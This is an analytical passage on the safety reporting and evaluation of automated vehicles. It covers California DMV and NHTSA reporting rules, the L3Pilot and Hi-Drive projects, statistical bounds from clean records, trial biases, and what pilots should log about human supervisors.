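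California's DMV ended disengagement reports in April 2026, as the industry had asked. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that the reports mixed failures with routine and precautionary switches to manual control and gave no "meaningful safety insights". That complaint about the numbers is fair, but the old definition did not require companies to report routine switches, so clearer instructions and some checking might have solved the problem.

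Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation predicts that the failure would have ended harmlessly. This is an improvement, because companies could previously leave such failures out, but the rule may not cover mistakes by software that is working as designed. Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions because engineers had programmed it to. If an attentive safety driver had braked for her, Uber could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned and might not have reported a very informative intervention.

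The new form, California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025), has columns for the permit, date, time, place and cause, but not for who noticed the problem, where the driver was looking, how quickly the driver reacted or what happened next. The form also covers Level 3 cars on sale, but manufacturers may omit the date, time and place for privately owned cars, which makes it very hard to match those cars' failures to crashes.

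Companies must also file monthly reports on mileage, hard braking by the automated system, and immobilisations. The immobilisation report comes closest to measuring remote support, since it includes how long the car was stopped, whether remote assistance had tried to move it, and who finally moved it. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve or drive the car. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, crews, tow trucks and first responders moved 64 Waymo cars, while almost 1,600 stops lasted two minutes or more. The new report might therefore have captured only about 4 per cent of the long stops.

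SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, also objected that companies only certify that their staff will respond to emergency officials within 30 seconds. The companies do not have to report regularly whether staff meet that standard, so a dispatcher could again spend 53 minutes on hold without affecting the monthly figures.

The text adopted by the California DMV delays the new monthly reports until 120 days after the rules took effect, or about late August 2026. The last full year of disengagement data ended in November 2025, so takeovers in the almost nine months between may not appear in either series. Except for the braking reports, which are limited to testing, the new reports will also cover deployment, where companies never had to report disengagements.

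### What counts as a crash in the federal records

The US regulator, NHTSA, has collected crash reports under a standing order since 2021. NHTSA says the current version took effect on 16 June 2025. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, the agency kept the order unchanged and said it was planning a permanent regulation.

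A crash is reportable only if the automation was on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it. The other reporting conditions depend on the system.

| What happened | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system (Level 3 and above) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
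| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only, and the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something | No report | Monthly report |

The 30-second window suits the study of human control. NHTSA chose it to allow for the handover between the system and the driver and for confusion about which of them is driving. It is also twice as long as the Gothenburg drivers took to resume their normal pattern of looking at the road. A company cannot leave a serious crash out of the data even if its driver grabbed the wheel just before impact.

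Under its crash-reporting order, NHTSA does not collect mileage, near misses or interventions that prevented a crash. A supervisor who prevents 99 crashes and fails to prevent one produces a single report, so nobody can calculate a supervisor's failure rate from the reports alone. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects and can ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation, which is reasonable for that purpose. It also says the order does not support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. A company has to learn of a crash before it can report it, so a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data may look worse than one whose vehicles do not.

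The 2025 amendments also make trends harder to interpret. If another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and causes $800 of damage, the robotaxi company usually no longer has to report it. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore come from the new reporting threshold. NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to confirm that they had no crashes in a month, though California still requires this of companies with testing permits.

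### L3Pilot's shared database

The European project L3Pilot collected data about ordinary driving as well as unusual events. Metz (2021) describes how the project made different carmakers' recordings comparable. The partners converted each trip into a common format. Selected partners then used common scripts to divide the trip into driving scenarios, such as following another car, and calculated summary figures for each scenario. They uploaded only those figures to the shared database, without identifying the source.

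According to L3Pilot (2021), 11 vehicle owners contributed motorway data and three contributed urban data. Competitors could pool results without sharing their raw recordings, but the pooled data omit the sequence of events needed to study control. For example, the shortest time to collision in a scenario does not show whether the driver had noticed the danger.

| Record | Who decides what counts | What it omits about the person |
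|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports, until 2026 | The testing company, under a state definition | Missed interventions and attention |
| California system-failure reports, from 2026 | The company, under a narrower state definition | Who noticed, how quickly they reacted and whether it helped |
| Federal crash reports | NHTSA sets the thresholds; the company estimates minor damage | Successful interventions and time spent supervising |
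| L3Pilot's open driving data | The project partners | Take-overs and differences between prototypes |

### How poor supervision can lower the disengagement rate

The number of disengagements per mile depends on how often the car is about to do something dangerous, how often its supervisor notices, and how often the supervisor steps in just to be safe. Two companies could each drive 10,000 miles in equally good cars and still report different rates, because their supervisors could differ in how often they notice danger or step in as a precaution.

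| | Needed | Made | Missed | Precautionary | Recorded disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, city streets | 100 | 99 | 1 | 200 | 299 |
| Company B, same streets | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Company B, easier route | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Company B records a third as many disengagements as Company A on the same streets, although its supervisors miss 20 times as many dangerous situations. When Company B moves to an easier route, its disengagement rate falls by 90%, even though neither the car nor the supervisors have improved. The supervisors still miss one in five needed interventions.

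Most of Company B's misses would probably cause no harm, because another driver would brake or a pedestrian would step back. These misses would not appear in disengagement reports or crash reports. If the company told its supervisors to intervene less, its published rate would improve at once, but the added danger might not become visible until somebody was hurt.

### What a clean record can prove

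Suppose a supervisor misses each needed intervention with probability p, and one miss does not make another more likely. The chance of no misses in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule works for crashes over a distance, with n in kilometres or miles.

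| Record, supposing nothing went wrong | Rate it could not rule out |
|---|---|
| L3Pilot: 220,000 automated km, no serious crash | One every 73,000 km |
| California's minimum before a driverless permit for a light vehicle: 50,000 test miles, no crash | One every 17,000 miles |
| Charlotte shuttle: 267 interventions, all successful | 1.1 per cent of interventions failing |

California's minimum mileage is low for establishing a crash rate. One crash every 17,000 miles is about 30 times the rate often given for police-reported crashes by human drivers, which is one every 500,000 miles. In addition to the mileage, the DMV requires companies to describe a safety case.

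Evidence about deaths takes far longer to collect. At the illustrative rate of five deaths per billion kilometres used earlier for Tesla's Dutch approval, a fleet would have to drive 600 million kilometres without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That is more than Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

These bounds are also optimistic, because they treat every kilometre or intervention as an independent test of the same system. L3Pilot's distance came from many different prototypes. If the 11 motorway contributors had driven equal shares of the 200,000 automated motorway kilometres, a contributor with no serious crashes could not have ruled out a rate of one every 6,000 km.

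In Charlotte, 119 of the 267 interventions were at traffic lights, where the attendant usually drove the shuttle through the junction. Success at that task is poor evidence that an attendant would brake successfully for a child. The log also omits hazards the attendant failed to notice, so the 1.1 per cent bound applies only to interventions that failed after the attendant had begun them. The share of hazards missed could be much higher.

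### Better automation gives people less to be tested on

To show that supervisors miss fewer than 1 per cent of needed interventions, a pilot must include about 300 cases where intervention was needed, with no misses. As the automation improves, these cases become rarer, so the vehicles must drive farther to encounter enough of them.

| Average distance between needed interventions | Distance required to observe 300 |
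|---|---|
| 100 km | 30,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 3 million km |
| 1 million km | 300 million km |

The company cannot simply reuse results from an earlier version of the software, because its supervisors had more practice then and more reason to expect trouble. By the time the pilot has covered 3 million km, the company will probably have changed the software again.

A worse supervisor does not necessarily mean a more dangerous vehicle, because the overall risk depends on both parts:

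dangerous failures per km = needed interventions per km × share missed

If a car needs help every 100 km and its supervisor misses 1 per cent of those occasions, there is a dangerous failure every 10,000 km. Suppose the car improves until it needs help only every 10,000 km, but the supervisor now misses 20 per cent of those occasions. Dangerous failures then occur every 50,000 km, a fifth as often as before, even though the supervisor is 20 times more likely to miss a needed intervention. The lower failure rate comes from the improvement in the car and does not prove that supervision works.

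### How trials differ from deployment

Even a large and well-recorded pilot tests people under unusual conditions. Each condition changes the result in a direction that researchers can often predict.

| Condition in the trial | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Employers train the supervisors and watch them | Supervision looks better than it would among customers |
| People use the system for hours or days | Attention looks better; use of the controls may look worse |
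| The organisers choose the routes | Easy routes make the automation look better; difficult routes make it look worse but keep supervisors alert |
| The system is new to its users | Supervisors look more attentive |
| Several people look after each vehicle | Help looks faster and more dependable |
| The vehicle is a prototype | The automation may look worse than the finished product |

Training and monitoring safety drivers helps only if it is actually done. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the videos, so monitoring gave its trial little protection. Trial results are also less biased when the deployed service employs professionals too, as a shuttle or robotaxi company does.

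Short trials can overstate some problems and miss others. Some of the test-track drivers fumbled with unfamiliar buttons when they took over from Level 3 automation, which practice would probably fix. But drivers' attention gets worse with practice, and the month-long Volvo trial recorded a decline that a one-day study would have missed.

Novelty also affects people outside the vehicle. Drivers may give an unfamiliar shuttle plenty of room, which makes its attendant's job easier. Once they know it always yields, they may start cutting in front of it, as drivers in Ski apparently learned to do at junctions.

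Having many helpers per vehicle can completely hide a staffing problem. Some Hamburg shuttles had two attendants on board, and the driverless service in Escrennes had only two shuttles. If two supervisors are free to help two vehicles, neither vehicle has to wait for an answer. Such a pilot cannot show the kind of queue that formed when hundreds of Waymo's cars requested help at once.

The main reason trial results might be too pessimistic is that the test cars are prototypes. L3Pilot (2022) warns that its test cars may behave differently from cars on sale, and that this may also affect the results about users. For example, a driver who distrusts a jerky prototype may watch it more closely than a smooth production car.

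Most of these conditions make supervisors look better than they would be in everyday use, so poor supervision in a trial is stronger evidence than good supervision. If trained employees cannot stay attentive for a few hours, car owners are unlikely to manage it for years. Good supervision by trained employees does not show that owners would do as well.

### Hi-Drive's road tests and simulated crashes

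Hi-Drive, L3Pilot's much larger successor, dealt with some of these limits. It ended with a public event in Brussels on 25 November 2025. ika RWTH Aachen's *Hi-Drive Final Event* (2025) describes a €60 million project with 53 partners and 37 prototype vehicles. Twenty teams carried out 45 operations on public roads and test tracks, with more than 6,000 test runs and 1,800 participants.

The Hi-Drive project deliberately tested its cars in difficult conditions. CORDIS reports that one car drove through an eight-kilometre tunnel in Germany despite radar interference and the loss of satellite positioning, and that others drove in bad weather in Finland at up to 50 km/h. These tests are useful evidence about where the technology can work. According to the project's final results, many tests took place in closed areas for safety reasons, and the project expects the systems to reach the market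 in the early 2030s.

Six thousand runs are far too few to measure rare crashes, so the safety estimates come from simulation. L3Pilot had taken a similar approach, and Fahrenkrog, Olleja and colleagues (2021) describe two of its methods. In a counterfactual simulation, researchers reconstruct a real crash or near-crash and rerun it with an automated car in place of the original. In a Monte Carlo simulation, they generate many artificial cases from the range of speeds and distances seen in real traffic, then compare the outcomes with and without automation.

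Hi-Drive's safety report covers 33 categories of conflict, all simulated with one model of an automated car. The researchers calibrated this model with data from the project's test runs and scaled the results up to Europe. If automated cars drove 30 per cent of the distance on suitable roads, the enhanced version of the system would prevent about 18 to 19 per cent of motorway accidents compared with today's traffic, or 16 to 17 per cent compared with traffic in which every car has the mandatory driver assistance.

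These are forecasts for a generic car, and results for a real product could be better or worse. The simulation also had to model what happens when a car reaches its limits. Connected Automated Driving's *EU Flagship project explores the diverse impacts of automated driving* (2026) reports a new type of accident, in which a car slows or stops before its driver takes over. Hi-Drive estimated that these would make up 0.3 per cent of accidents on motorways. This estimate depends partly on how often drivers respond late, and Hi-Drive had no long-term customers whose responses it could measure.

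Hi-Drive also gathered views and measurements from 20,000 people through surveys, simulators and road studies, and examined driver monitoring, comfort and displays. CORDIS's *Addressing challenges toward the deployment of higher automation* lists publications on where people look during hands-off driving and why they might nap when it is not allowed. The list also includes both papers on the 30 Gothenburg drivers, so treating L3Pilot and Hi-Drive as separate confirmation would count those drives twice.

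According to the final results, the project aimed first to understand how people interact with the system and what they think of it, and then to demonstrate it in a wider range of conditions. But the cars were still prototypes, so this research is weak evidence about people who have used such a system daily for a year.

### What a pilot should log

The records suggested earlier for the Delft framework would show whose reasons a vehicle follows and what people understand about it. To test whether people can meet a control requirement, a pilot also needs precise timings, a count of the opportunities to intervene and a way to identify cases where someone should have intervened but did not.

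| Item | What the pilot should log |
|---|---|
| The requirement | Before the trial: the exact task, the definition of a needed intervention and the highest acceptable failure rate |
| Exposure | Distance and hours with the automation on, by road type, speed, weather and software version |
| The person | Training, weeks of experience, time since the last break and other duties at that moment |
| Timing of each event | When the hazard became visible, when the system detected it, any alert, the person's first look and first action |
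| Result | What the person did, the smallest remaining gap or the impact speed, and whether the action helped |
| Likely result without help | A replay of what the vehicle would have done, stored separately from the original record |
| Missed and late interventions | Close calls, traffic violations, complaints and a random sample of uneventful driving |
| Remote support | Vehicles per person, waiting time, connection delay, the answer given and whether the vehicle used it |

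The cases described here lack a random sample more often than any other item. If reviewers watched 3,000 randomly chosen short clips and found no supervisor looking away for longer than allowed, they could conclude that such lapses occurred in at most about 0.1 per cent of the clips the trial could have produced. They would also need to check the road in each clip, since a supervisor can face forward and still miss a hazard.

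Simulated replays of interventions need more caution, because the company must guess how other road users would have reacted. The pilot's log should therefore include every intervention, with the replay added afterwards, so that a favourable simulation cannot remove an event from the count.

Once supervisors very rarely need to intervene, the organisers should stage failures that require them to. Airport security services do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. The organisers could make an automated car fail without warning on a closed track after several hours of normal driving, when its supervisor has had time to relax. Staged failures should be infrequent, because a supervisor who expects one every few minutes will stay unusually alert.

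Much of the recording technology already exists. California requires test vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies to keep it for three years. A pilot could apply the same rule to every intervention and include footage from the camera facing the supervisor. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues for an open, standard format that anyone can read without proprietary software, and for coding events as standard test scenarios. L3Pilot has published a format that covers both driver behaviour and safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *L3Pilot project open-sourced their log file format*.

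Companies will object to handing over video of their staff and customers. L3Pilot's method offers a compromise in which the company keeps the recordings and runs a common script to produce the required figures. The regulator would write the script and check original recordings it picks at random, because otherwise the company could still decide which events to leave out.
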